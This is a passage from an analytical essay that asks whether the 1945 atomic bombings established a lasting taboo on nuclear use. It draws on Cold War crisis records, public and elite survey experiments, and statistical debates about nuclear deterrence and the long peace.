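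These theories depend on Hiroshima to different degrees. The campaigners in Tannenwald's theory needed pictures and survivors of the bombing. Schelling's theory requires only that people regard nuclear weapons as a separate kind of weapon, which they might have done without the bombing.

Poison gas offers a comparison. In 1945, Franck and colleagues thought public revulsion had kept gas out of the war, while Conant told the senators it had gone unused because it was ineffective. American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb* reports that half of Americans polled in August 1945 opposed gassing the Japanese even if it would have reduced American casualties. Revulsion at the gas attacks of the First World War was therefore real and lasting, but it did not stop Italy from using gas in Ethiopia or Japan from using it in China, where the victims could not retaliate with gas. If the same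 pattern held for the bomb, Hiroshima would have protected the Soviet Union, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons, better than North Korea or Vietnam, which could not.

### What the records should show

At least four explanations of non-use do not involve a taboo, and each implies that officials would have said something different in private.

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
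|---|---|
| Too few bombs | Leaders become readier to use them as the stockpile grows |
| Poor targets | Officers object that the bomb would not work, and stop objecting when a good target appears |
| Fear of Soviet retaliation | Leaders are readiest in the early 1950s, when Soviet forces can do least |
| Allied objections | Leaders hold back most where they need allied bases or troops |
| Taboo | Leaders refuse even when they think use would pay, and say in private that it is wrong |

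The last two are hard to separate, because allies may have objected out of horror at Hiroshima. Silence is also ambiguous, since officials who don't suggest using the bomb may think it unthinkable or merely useless. The most informative evidence therefore comes from officials who wanted to use it and complained about what was stopping them.

### Korea

On the first night of the Korean War, in June 1950, Truman asked the Air Force whether it could destroy Soviet bases in the Far East. The Air Force said it could with atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the war. In July, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, suggested using the bomb to cut the routes into Korea from Manchuria and the Soviet Union. In December, after China entered the war, he sent Washington a list of targets for more than thirty bombs.

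The State Department supplied most of the written objections to using the bomb in Korea. Paul Nitze, its head of planning, reported in November 1950 that enemy troops would seldom gather in large enough numbers to justify using a bomb, and that attacking Manchurian cities would probably bring in the Soviet Union. John Emmerson, a planner for the Far East, wrote that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster" and that using it would turn world opinion against the United States even if ordinary bombing could have done the same damage. That status presumably came from the bomb's use on Japan. On 30 November Truman told reporters that the bomb's use was under active consideration, but added that it should not be used on innocent men, women and children. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to discuss it.

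According to Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman's tight control of the bomb also helped prevent its use in Korea and establish a norm of non-use. Truman released a few bombs to the military in 1951, which Wellerstein reads as part of an unspoken bargain for the dismissal of MacArthur. Wellerstein's account plausibly explains why MacArthur did not get his thirty bombs, but Truman's revulsion at the bomb had limits. In a private note of January 1952, he imagined an ultimatum threatening to eliminate Moscow, Peking and other cities, though he never sent it. Ross objects that the book does not follow Truman's influence into later administrations.

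The next administration tried to undo the attitude that Wellerstein describes. In February 1953 Eisenhower suggested that the Kaesong area, where Chinese and North Korean troops were massing, would be a good target for atomic weapons. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down what he called the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting on 31 March, the two men agreed that they would have to destroy the "tabu" surrounding the bomb, but Dulles admitted that they could not use the bomb in the present state of world opinion.

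The Army's objections were more practical. General J. Lawton Collins, its chief of staff, told officials that month that the enemy was dug in along 150 miles of front, and warned that Pusan and Inchon, the ports that supplied the American forces, would be ideal targets if the Soviets retaliated. In May the council nevertheless approved in principle a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the armistice talks failed. The talks succeeded in July, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

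Dulles's complaint is the strongest evidence for a taboo in the Korean War records, because he had no reason to invent a constraint he resented. However, he was describing other people's opinions as a problem for American policy. Neither he nor Eisenhower said that using the bomb again would be wrong.

### Indochina and Taiwan

In the spring of 1954 Vietnamese communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. A Pentagon study group concluded that three small atomic weapons would be enough to break the siege, and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the idea to Dulles. Army planners replied that atomic weapons would not reduce the number of ground troops needed to win in Indochina. Britain refused to join any intervention.

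The most quoted remark about Hiroshima in any of these crises comes from the one over Dien Bien Phu. Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose wrote that the president told his adviser Robert Cutler that the United States couldn't use "those awful things against Asians for the second time in less than ten years". Ambrose's source was his own interviews, and in 2010 the Eisenhower Library reported that he had greatly exaggerated how much time he had spent with Eisenhower. Cutler's note from 30 April 1954 gives a different impression, recording doubts that the bomb would be effective around Dien Bien Phu and a suggestion that the Americans might give the French a few bombs. Cutler wrote the note at the time, so it deserves more weight than the quotation.

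Communist China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and again in 1958, and both times American commanders told the president that defending the islands might require nuclear weapons. In March 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". British and Canadian leaders did not want a war over the islands. The crisis eased in April, when China offered to negotiate.

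The 1958 crisis is better documented, thanks to a secret history that Morton Halperin wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1966. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed small nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields, followed if necessary by attacks as far north as Shanghai. He accepted that the Soviets would almost certainly retaliate against Taiwan and possibly against Okinawa. Eisenhower decided in August that any fighting must begin with conventional weapons, which surprised Air Force commanders who had planned only for nuclear ones. Khrushchev did not explicitly threaten to answer a nuclear attack on China in kind until September, so his threat cannot have caused the decision. But American officials already expected retaliation, as Twining's forecast shows. Dulles complained that the United States would have to revise its whole defence if adverse world opinion would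 keep it from using nuclear weapons when it mattered.

### Vietnam

By 1966 the United States had about 31,000 nuclear weapons and was fighting North Vietnam, which had none. In September 1964, while campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who had talked of using small atomic weapons to strip the jungle, President Lyndon Johnson had said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He added that no nation had used the atom against another for nineteen years. He was counting from Nagasaki, but he appealed more to the length of the record than to what had happened there.

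In 1966, four scientists who advised the Pentagon, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied the military case for using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* concluded that the forests offered few good targets, while American bases, ports and airfields would be excellent targets if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons. It also concluded that the political effects of American first use would be uniformly bad. The study deliberately left out morality, so its conclusion shows that prudence could be enough to argue against nuclear use.

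In early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland began preparing to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam. President Johnson ordered him to stop. Westmoreland later wrote in his memoirs that using a few small nuclear weapons might have sent Hanoi a message, as the two atomic bombs had "spoken convincingly" to Japan. This was the opposite of the lesson Teller and Conant had in mind for Hiroshima. In April 1972, a White House tape recorded Richard Nixon telling Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb. Kissinger answered that it would be too much. Nixon said in 1985 that he had rejected the idea because the available targets were not military. The United States lost the war without using a nuclear weapon.

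A shortage of bombs stops explaining American restraint fairly early. The stockpile grew from about 300 in 1950 to 1,700 in 1954 and more than 7,000 in 1958, yet the United States still did not use them. A lack of good targets explains much of the restraint in Korea and Vietnam, but not the decisions against nuclear strikes on Kaesong in 1953 or Chinese airfields in 1958. Fear of Soviet retaliation mattered even in 1953, because American ports and bases in Asia were exposed long before American cities were.

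Adverse opinion abroad comes up in the records of every crisis, and it was one of Dulles's main complaints in 1953 and 1958. Hiroshima probably contributed to that opinion. But the records contain no clear case of a president who thought a nuclear attack would be advantageous and refused because it was wrong. The records fit Paul's account of reputation best, at least for the 1950s. Later evidence on how the public and officials feel about the bomb bears more directly on Tannenwald's claim that leaders came to share the taboo.

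### If nobody had bombed a city in 1945

Latham's imagined history in Genealogies of Modernity stops in 1950, when North Japan invades the South. If that war had gone as badly for the Americans as the real one in Korea, Truman would have had up to 300 bombs and no photographs of Hiroshima. He might never have issued the order of August 1945 that reserved the decision to use the bombs to himself, so the military might have controlled them. MacArthur's list of thirty targets would have looked more like an ordinary bombing plan, and Emmerson would have had no "monster" to warn about. If the Soviet programme had also started later without an American example, the Americans would have had less reason to fear retaliation.

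A later first use could also have been much larger. The United States tested a fission bomb with a yield of 500,000 tons of TNT in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb with a yield of 15 million tons in 1954. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so these weapons would have destroyed about 10 and 100 times as much area as the 16,000-ton Hiroshima bomb did.

It takes some arithmetic to see how much the lesson would have to achieve. Let *D* be the deaths in a later nuclear war, and *r* the amount by which Hiroshima and Nagasaki reduced the chance of that war. The lesson saved more lives than the two bombings took if

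*r* × *D* > 180,000.

If thirty bombs in Korea and Manchuria would have killed a million people, the bombings must have cut the chance of such an attack by more than 18 percentage points to prevent more expected deaths than they caused. If the later war would have killed 50 million, a cut of just over 0.36 points is enough. The second condition looks easier to meet, but the evidence that Hiroshima mattered comes mostly from the smaller wars. The prospect of retaliation gave superpower leaders a strong reason for restraint, whatever they remembered of 1945. The comparison also leaves out any lives the bombings saved by shortening the war with Japan, and any part of the lesson that a demonstration could have taught instead.

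Not using the bomb in 1945 might even have set a stronger example. Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to be able to tell the world that it had such a weapon and had not used it. If Truman had held the bomb back with an invasion of Japan ahead of him, a later president would have found it harder to justify using one over a valley in Korea. In *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power*, Yoshida and von Hippel (2016) conclude that such restraint would "perhaps not" have created as strong a taboo as the horror of the two cities did. Their description of a demonstration helps explain why. A fireball over Tokyo Bay would have faded within about eight seconds, seen by few officials and leaving no lasting evidence. A bomb over the forests near Tokyo would have flattened trees across three kilometres but killed no one.

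### Could tests have taught the same lesson?

Governments learned a great deal about the bomb without attacking anyone. The film that frightened Khrushchev came from tests, as did much of the evidence behind the Soviet physicists' warning of 1954. The hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 spread radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died that September. The outcry was worldwide. In May 1954, during a discussion of whether to suspend testing, Dulles told the National Security Council that people abroad were comparing the American military machine with Hitler's. A test had prompted the comparison that Franck's committee feared would follow the bombing of a city.

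In July 1946 the Navy exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll, and it sank only five. William Laurence, the *New York Times* reporter who had covered the bomb since Trinity, wrote afterwards that the public had largely lost its awe of the bomb. A desert demonstration in 1945 might have left the public similarly unimpressed. When fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test made Japanese fishermen ill in 1954, their illness alarmed people partly because of Hiroshima. Tens of millions of Japanese people, who already knew what radiation had done to survivors, signed petitions against the hydrogen bomb.

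Even so, once weapons could destroy a hundred times the area of Hiroshima, any leader with competent scientific advice could have learned the main lesson from tests. The memory of the two bombed cities was hard to replace only in the few years before that. If the bombings of 1945 prevented a later nuclear attack, they most likely did so between 1950 and 1954, when the United States fought in Korea, considered joining the war in Indochina, and had hundreds of bombs that its generals could still regard as very large ordinary ones.

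## How strong is public and official aversion to nuclear use?

If the horror of 1945 became a moral rule, as Tannenwald argues, we would expect people today to reject nuclear weapons even when using them would save their own soldiers. Polls on the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki go back to the week of Japan's surrender. More recently, political scientists have described imaginary wars to thousands of people and asked what they would do.

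### Opinion on the 1945 bombings

Between 10 and 15 August 1945 Gallup asked Americans, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?", and 85 per cent approved (Gallup 2005). From 1990 it asked a similar question beginning "Looking back". Other pollsters worded the question differently. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) has the latest figures, and CBS News (2009) reported the Quinnipiac University poll in the table. The last column excludes people who gave no opinion.

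| Poll | Choice offered | For (%) | Against (%) | For, among those with a view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1945 | Approve or disapprove | 85 | 10 | 89 |
| Gallup, July 1990 | Approve or disapprove | 53 | 41 | 56 |
| Gallup, July 1995 | Approve or disapprove | 59 | 35 | 63 |
| Gallup, July 2005 | Approve or disapprove | 57 | 38 | 60 |
| Quinnipiac, 2009 | Right thing or wrong thing | 61 | 22 | 73 |
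| Pew, 2015 | Justified or not | 56 | 34 | 62 |
| Pew, June 2025 | Justified, not justified or not sure | 35 | 31 | 53 |

The two Pew polls, which show a drop from 56 to 35 per cent, are not directly comparable, because in 2025 Pew offered "not sure" for the first time and a third of respondents chose it. Among people with a view, the share calling the bombings justified was about the same as in 1990. Most of the measured decline therefore happened before 1990, though it may continue with the next generation. In 2025, 27 per cent of adults under 30 called the bombings justified, against 48 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

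Approval of the bombings does not show that people would support using the bomb again. In 2005, 80 per cent of Americans thought the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, so many were probably judging a particular decision in 1945. A 1991 Detroit Free Press survey, cited by Pew Research Center, found that 63 per cent of Americans but only 29 per cent of Japanese thought the attacks were a justified means of ending the war.

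### Choosing in an imaginary war

If Americans hold a taboo against using nuclear weapons, they should refuse to use them whatever the benefit. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this by presenting the American public with a plan to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory and varying how well conventional weapons would work. In one version, a conventional strike was as likely to succeed as a nuclear one. In another, the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional strike 70 per cent, according to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), which covered an early draft.

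Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose sharply when those weapons had the advantage. Most people who still refused feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. That is a prudent reason, similar to the concern for reputation that Paul attributes to leaders, and a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated Truman's choice in a scenario that a representative sample of Americans read in July 2015. Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf, Congress declares war, and the president can either send troops to march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city (Stanford News, 2017). More than half of the respondents preferred the bomb. Sagan told a Harvard audience that about 60 per cent approved of the strike if it killed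 100,000 civilians, and almost as many if it killed two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

This could have been peculiar to the country that had dropped the bomb. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), compared Americans with British, French and Israeli citizens. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) describes the experiment. Each group read a mock news article about terrorists in Libya preparing a chemical attack on the reader's own capital that would kill about 3,000 people. A nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of stopping them and a conventional strike 45 per cent, and either would kill 2,700 people. On these figures the nuclear strike is better, so anyone who chose the conventional one must have objected to the weapon itself or worried about effects that the article left out.

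A majority or near majority of the public in the United States, Britain, France and Israel supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, and support fell when they would kill more civilians. Israelis were the most willing to use them and the British the least, with the French and the Americans about equal. The United States got the bomb first and is the only country to have used it, but this history does not seem to have made its public unusually averse to nuclear use or unusually willing to support it.

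In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues returned to the Iranian war scenario, using surveys of 2,957 American adults from the autumn of 2024. They varied how many American soldiers the bomb would save. When the scenario mentioned no troop losses, about one person in seven chose the nuclear strike. When it would save 40,000 soldiers, 50 per cent chose a strike that killed 100,000 Iranians, and 36 per cent chose one that killed two million. More than a fifth chose the bomb to save only 100 soldiers, which in the two-million-death version meant killing 20,000 Iranians for each American saved.

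Support for nuclear use also depended on which options people were given. People who had first chosen between a ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill two million later saw a third option, a strike on another part of the city that would kill 100,000. Total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, and 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike. One called it "kind of like a bargain". The experiment suggests that a small strike looks more acceptable beside a huge one. Military staffs give presidents similar sets of options, as General Twining did over Taiwan in 1958.

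Republicans chose the bomb about twice as often as Democrats. Most of that gap disappeared when Slovic and colleagues compared people with similar attitudes to punishment, measured by questions such as whether some people deserve to suffer. Women were more willing than men to use the bomb in every version that specified the number of American deaths, and less willing in the versions that did not. In the 2025 Pew poll, by contrast, 51 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women thought the 1945 bombings were justified. Support for past bombings therefore seems to be a poor predictor of what someone would choose in a new war.

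### Showing people the victims

In the published debate *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino said they found these results "deeply troubling" and wanted research on what might reduce public support for such strikes. An obvious candidate is knowledge of what the bomb does to people. Testing whether that knowledge reduces support would also be the most direct test of the claim that Hiroshima taught restraint.

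Koch and Wells (2019), in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, worked with the polling firm YouGov to test whether information about the effects of nuclear weapons changes support for using them. Respondents chose between nuclear and conventional bombs for an attack on a country that was trying to develop nuclear weapons. One group was told nothing about the effects, a second read about the damage to buildings and the surroundings, and a third read about what would happen to civilians. In the first group, 22 per cent chose the nuclear strike, compared with 14 per cent in the third. Some in the first group thought it would be quick, and one preferred it because people would not "linger on" as they might after a cruise missile attack.

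The change was much larger when respondents were asked whether they would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike. Without the information, 67 per cent approved, compared with 35 per cent with it. According to War Prevention Initiative's digest of Koch and Wells's 2021 article, the information reduced support for both moral and self-interested reasons, and an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also reduced it.

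This is good evidence that learning the details of Hiroshima can restrain people, but the memory of the event restrains them much less. In 2025, 83 per cent of Americans told Pew that they knew at least a little about the bombings. Most of Koch and Wells's respondents had presumably heard of them, yet two-thirds of those who weren't given the details would still have approved of a president's nuclear strike. Those who read the details answered soon afterwards, so the effect may fade.

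The American government did not try to teach nuclear restraint in 1945. Koch and Wells write that officials played down the bomb's effects because they feared that outrage would make it unusable, and that Groves told a Senate committee in November that radiation was a pleasant way to die. If Hiroshima made people more restrained, it was mostly because of what journalists, doctors and survivors told them. This agrees with Tannenwald's account of the taboo.

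### Do officials think differently?

Voters do not order nuclear strikes, so the attitudes of people closer to the decision matter too. Some of the evidence on these attitudes comes from war games, in which officials and officers play out an imaginary crisis. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a recent article on why states do not use nuclear weapons, cites one such study, the political scientist Reid Pauly's 2018 work on American games. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the war-game evidence, reporting that players often have strong views on nuclear weapons and may resist recommending a strike. It also cites earlier research that found a strong aversion among elites even when a nuclear strike had major military advantages.

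Their own survey is less reassuring. They asked 103 British members of parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones to imagine advising their president or prime minister. In the scenario, Iran has killed 4,700 of their country's troops with missiles and nerve gas, after their leader publicly threatened a nuclear response. A nuclear strike has a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, and a large conventional strike has a moderate chance. Some participants read that 81 per cent of the public supported nuclear retaliation, and others read that 81 per cent opposed it.

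| Group | Likely to advise a nuclear strike if the public opposes it | If the public supports it |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The figures for members of parliament come from about fifty people in each column, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, a fifth of the members would probably have advised a nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons, even though most voters opposed it. The leader's threat may have raised all the figures, because it made a conventional response look like backing down.

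Public opinion mattered less in a second scenario, where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. In a third, participants judged whether India would retaliate against Pakistan after a nuclear attack on Indian troops. More of them expected retaliation when they read that the Indian public wanted it. If real leaders respond in the same way, public opinion can restrain or encourage them, depending on whether the public is averse to nuclear use or wants revenge. Surveys of ordinary citizens would then be more relevant than critics suggest.

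### Objections to the experiments

The political scientists Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland point out that ordinary polls find strong opposition to nuclear use in the same countries where the experiments find support. In January 2025, for example, Battistelli and Farruggia asked 802 Italians about the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, and 81 per cent answered that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different and always wrong to use. They explain the gap by arguing that polls measure a considered opinion, while experiments measure a more emotional attitude under pressure. This is plausible, but it leaves open which would prevail in a real crisis.

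The experiments also push people toward supporting nuclear use. The headline of the mock article about Libya reported the Joint Chiefs' view that a nuclear strike would double the chance of success, and the article included no opposing view. Washington Monthly notes that the Joint Chiefs offered no opinion in the Iranian scenario, though in reality foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a nuclear attack. Diplomats, Army generals and allied governments did so during the Cold War. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios have no real political stakes, and based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

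A forced choice can also exaggerate support. Slovic and colleagues asked people what they would prefer "if you had to choose" between a nuclear strike and a costly ground war, with no option to negotiate or stop fighting. Even so, about 70 per cent of the answers favoured continuing the war. Asking whether people would approve of a president's decision may measure trust in presidents more than opinions about the bomb. Koch and Wells got both their 22 and 67 per cent figures from the same respondents.

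Sagan and Valentino reply that their scenarios are realistic because they involve plausible enemies, and that their respondents are, if anything, less emotional than Americans were in 1945. They therefore regard their surveys as a cautious estimate of public support in a real war. But support was much lower during the Korean War than in the Iranian experiment, although real soldiers were dying. In August 1950, with American troops retreating, Gallup found that 60 per cent of Americans thought the United States should not use the atomic bomb in Korea, and 12 per cent had no opinion. However, Gallup did not tell people how many lives the bomb would save, and some may have feared Soviet retaliation.

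Sagan warned against applying the Iranian results to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. The political scientist Joshua Schwartz's experiments in the United States and India have the same limit. He reports in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent of people supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, but none of the targets in his experiments could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The public's aversion seems weakest where the victim cannot retaliate, as governments' aversion to poison gas was between the world wars.

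### Is the norm weakening?

Battistelli and Farruggia think the taboo on nuclear use is eroding. Russia, which has about 5,500 nuclear warheads, invaded Ukraine, which had given up the warheads on its territory. Russia has also made repeated nuclear threats since 2022. Battistelli and Farruggia note that public opinion in Germany and the Netherlands has moved from opposing to supporting the presence of NATO nuclear weapons. But people can want a deterrent close by without wanting it used, and fear of a Russian attack is enough to explain the change.

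The experiments cannot settle whether the norm against nuclear use is weakening, because researchers seldom repeat them with the same kind of sample. In a 2015 survey, more than half of Americans chose to use the bomb to save 20,000 soldiers. In Slovic's 2024 surveys, support rose with the number of soldiers saved and reached 50 per cent only at 40,000, so it was below half at 20,000. This suggests that the norm is not weakening, but the comparison is rough because the 2024 participants were paid online volunteers, not a representative sample.

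Russia's conduct is also hard to interpret. It has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, even when the war was going badly. The possible explanations are the same as in the American cases, and historians will have to wait a long time for the private Russian records that might show which is right.

The lesson of Hiroshima may be easier to lose than the tradition of non-use. By 2025, fewer than 100,000 of the Japanese survivors were still alive, and their average age was over 86 (Swissinfo, 2025). But Koch and Wells's respondents had never met a survivor, and a description of what happens to civilians still halved their approval of a president's nuclear strike.

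## Did nuclear deterrence keep the great powers at peace?

Aversion to using the bomb seems to be weakest when the victim cannot retaliate. Many political scientists think that fear of retaliation has prevented wars as well as nuclear attacks. The great powers have not fought a general war with one another since 1945, and Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday*, notes that even conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been extremely rare. The economist Jacob Viner speculated as early as November 1945 that the weapons might prevent war.

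### How deterrence works in theory

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave one of the best-known statements of the theory in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He separates deterrence from defence, which means making an attack too difficult to carry out. A country can deter an attack even if it cannot defend its cities. Once two rivals can deter each other, neither can profit from an all-out war.

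Waltz thought that nuclear weapons changed how leaders calculate. Earlier governments often gambled on war because defeat would be distant and its damage limited. In 1941, for example, Japan attacked the United States in the hope that a series of unlikely events would end in a compromise peace. A leader who faces a nuclear rival does not need to predict how a war would unfold, because losing even one city would outweigh almost any gain. Jervis (1988), in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, adds that the destruction could come within days or hours, whereas governments in earlier wars could hope to negotiate before the damage became unbearable.

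All of this assumes that a country's weapons would survive an attack. If its bombers stand on a few known airfields, an enemy that strikes first might destroy most of them on the ground. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival is about to attack. It expects to lose *S* lives if the rival strikes first. If it strikes first itself, it expects to lose *F* lives to whatever weapons the rival has left. Counting only its own losses, the government does better by striking first if

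*p* > *F* / *S*.

When the rival's forces are secure, *F* is almost as large as *S*, so the government would strike first only if it were nearly certain of an attack. When they are exposed, *F* is small and a modest suspicion is enough. Suspicion is also self-reinforcing, since each government knows that the other is making the same calculation. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) builds a fuller model on the same idea, in which the incentive to strike first depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects the other to do.

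Secure nuclear forces may make smaller wars more likely. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides confident that neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight smaller ones. Similarly, in Trager's model, conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, presumably because any fighting might then turn nuclear.

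Jervis doubts that leaders can ever be confident of keeping a limited war limited. Such a war could escalate even if neither government wanted it to, so the danger of total destruction should discourage small wars too, but it has not always done so. Soviet and Chinese troops skirmished on their border when both countries had the bomb, and in 1973 Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights.

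### Did the peace need the bomb?

In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace". According to E-International Relations, he attributed it partly to nuclear weapons, which made it harder for leaders to feel the optimism that starts wars. Waltz gave equal weight to nuclear weapons and bipolarity, the division of power between two dominant states. Each superpower had one obvious rival to watch and relied mainly on its own strength, so it was less likely to misjudge the balance of power. The United States and the Soviet Union would have been far more powerful than any other state after 1945 even without the bomb.

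*The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, 1988) went much further, arguing that four things would have prevented a third world war even without nuclear weapons: the memory of the second, the satisfaction of both superpowers with what they had won, a Soviet ideology that preferred revolution to conquest, and a general belief that small wars could grow into big ones. Mueller argued that even if the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising its industry as it had after 1941. Stalin knew what that industry could do, since the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks during the war. Mueller compared a conventional world war to a jump from the fifth floor and a nuclear one to a jump from the fiftieth, and argued that anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both.

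Jervis agreed that both superpowers were basically satisfied, but he thought the comparison between conventional and nuclear war was misleading. The Second World War destroyed the governments that started it, while the Allies survived and some of them gained a good deal. A state with conventional weapons can hope to be on the winning side, or to win quickly, as Germany did in 1940. Countries that only want security have also gone to war, because making one country safer often makes another less safe. Nuclear weapons removed everyone's hope of winning with few losses.

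The early Cold War fits Mueller's argument better. Between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union had no bomb, yet the United States did not try to free Eastern Europe by force. The Soviet army's ability to overrun Western Europe was probably one reason, which would mean that conventional forces helped deter the only nuclear power. The American bomb also did not stop Stalin from approving the invasion of South Korea.

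Mueller concedes that nuclear weapons might help in an extreme case, such as the rise of another Hitler, and calls them "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". But they would also make a war far worse if it came. If a nuclear world war would kill ten times as many people as a conventional one, nuclear weapons reduce expected deaths only if they make a world war less than a tenth as likely. The less likely a world war was without the bomb, the fewer deaths deterrence could prevent.

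### What the statistics can show

Several researchers have tried to settle the question by counting wars. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had them. When both did, war was much less likely, although the two took more risks in minor disputes. These results seemed to confirm both Waltz's optimism and Snyder's paradox.

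Bell and Miller (2015) re-analysed the data in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They report that the earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a figure that Bell and Miller (2013) traced to a computational error. With methods they considered more suitable, nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. They were also no more likely to clash at low levels, once the analysis allowed for how often they had fought before they got the bomb. Bell and Miller point out that nuclear states have other reasons to avoid war, since most of them are far apart and a conventional war between great powers is expensive even without nuclear weapons.

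They also found that a nuclear state facing a non-nuclear one got into more minor conflicts, apparently because its interests expanded, but not into more wars. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* handles the differences between pairs of states in another way and finds that this emboldening effect is not robust, but that other countries are less likely to start military disputes with nuclear states. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states held back from serious violence, although the weapons had little effect on how often crises happened. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think that earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked indirect conflict. When they added a measure of it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more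 likely to fight each other indirectly, which gives Snyder some support.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked the broader question of whether large wars have become rarer at all. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), he concluded that the record since 1945 does not yet show that they have. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes the test, which covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 deaths. Large wars began about once every 6.2 years up to 1939, and about once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

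The sizes of wars vary enormously, so a long quiet period like the postwar one can occur by luck, even though it looks like progress. Clauset simulated many alternative histories in which nothing changed in 1945, keeping the date of each war and drawing its size at random from the whole record. About 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the real one after 1940. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it was statistically distinguishable from luck, and gave a range of 100 to 140 years in an interview with Nautilus.

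Clauset's result does not show that deterrence failed. There have been so few large wars that his test has little power, and he says that it cannot rule out a modest change. The test also covers the whole world, so more frequent wars elsewhere could hide a peace among the great powers. Deterrence theory does not predict peace between countries without nuclear weapons, such as Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) notes that, by contrast, the risk of dying in battle appears to have fallen since the Second World War. But world population has grown so quickly that dividing deaths by population nearly always produces a decline, and Clauset sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population.

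All these studies have too few cases. By 1964 five states had tested a bomb, which makes ten pairs, but three of those were pairs of allies (the United States, Britain and France). Today's nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, of which only a handful are serious rivals. The most important pair, the United States and the Soviet Union, is a single case. They went 42 years without a war between the first Soviet test and the Soviet collapse, but even if the true chance of war had been 7 per cent a year, they would have had about one chance in twenty of avoiding it for that long. The great powers of Europe had kept the peace for about as long before 1914, without nuclear weapons. Countries also do not get the bomb at random, since those with dangerous enemies want it most. The evidence is therefore enough to reject the claim that deterrence makes war practically impossible, but not to show whether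 it halved the risk or left it unchanged.

### From one nuclear power to two secure ones

Waltz argued that second-strike forces would deter any state, whatever its leaders were like, because leaders need only be sensitive to enormous losses. If he is right, two secure arsenals should keep the peace whether Washington or Moscow built the first bomb. America's having the bomb first could then matter mainly before both arsenals were secure, roughly from the Soviet test of 1949 to the mid-1960s.

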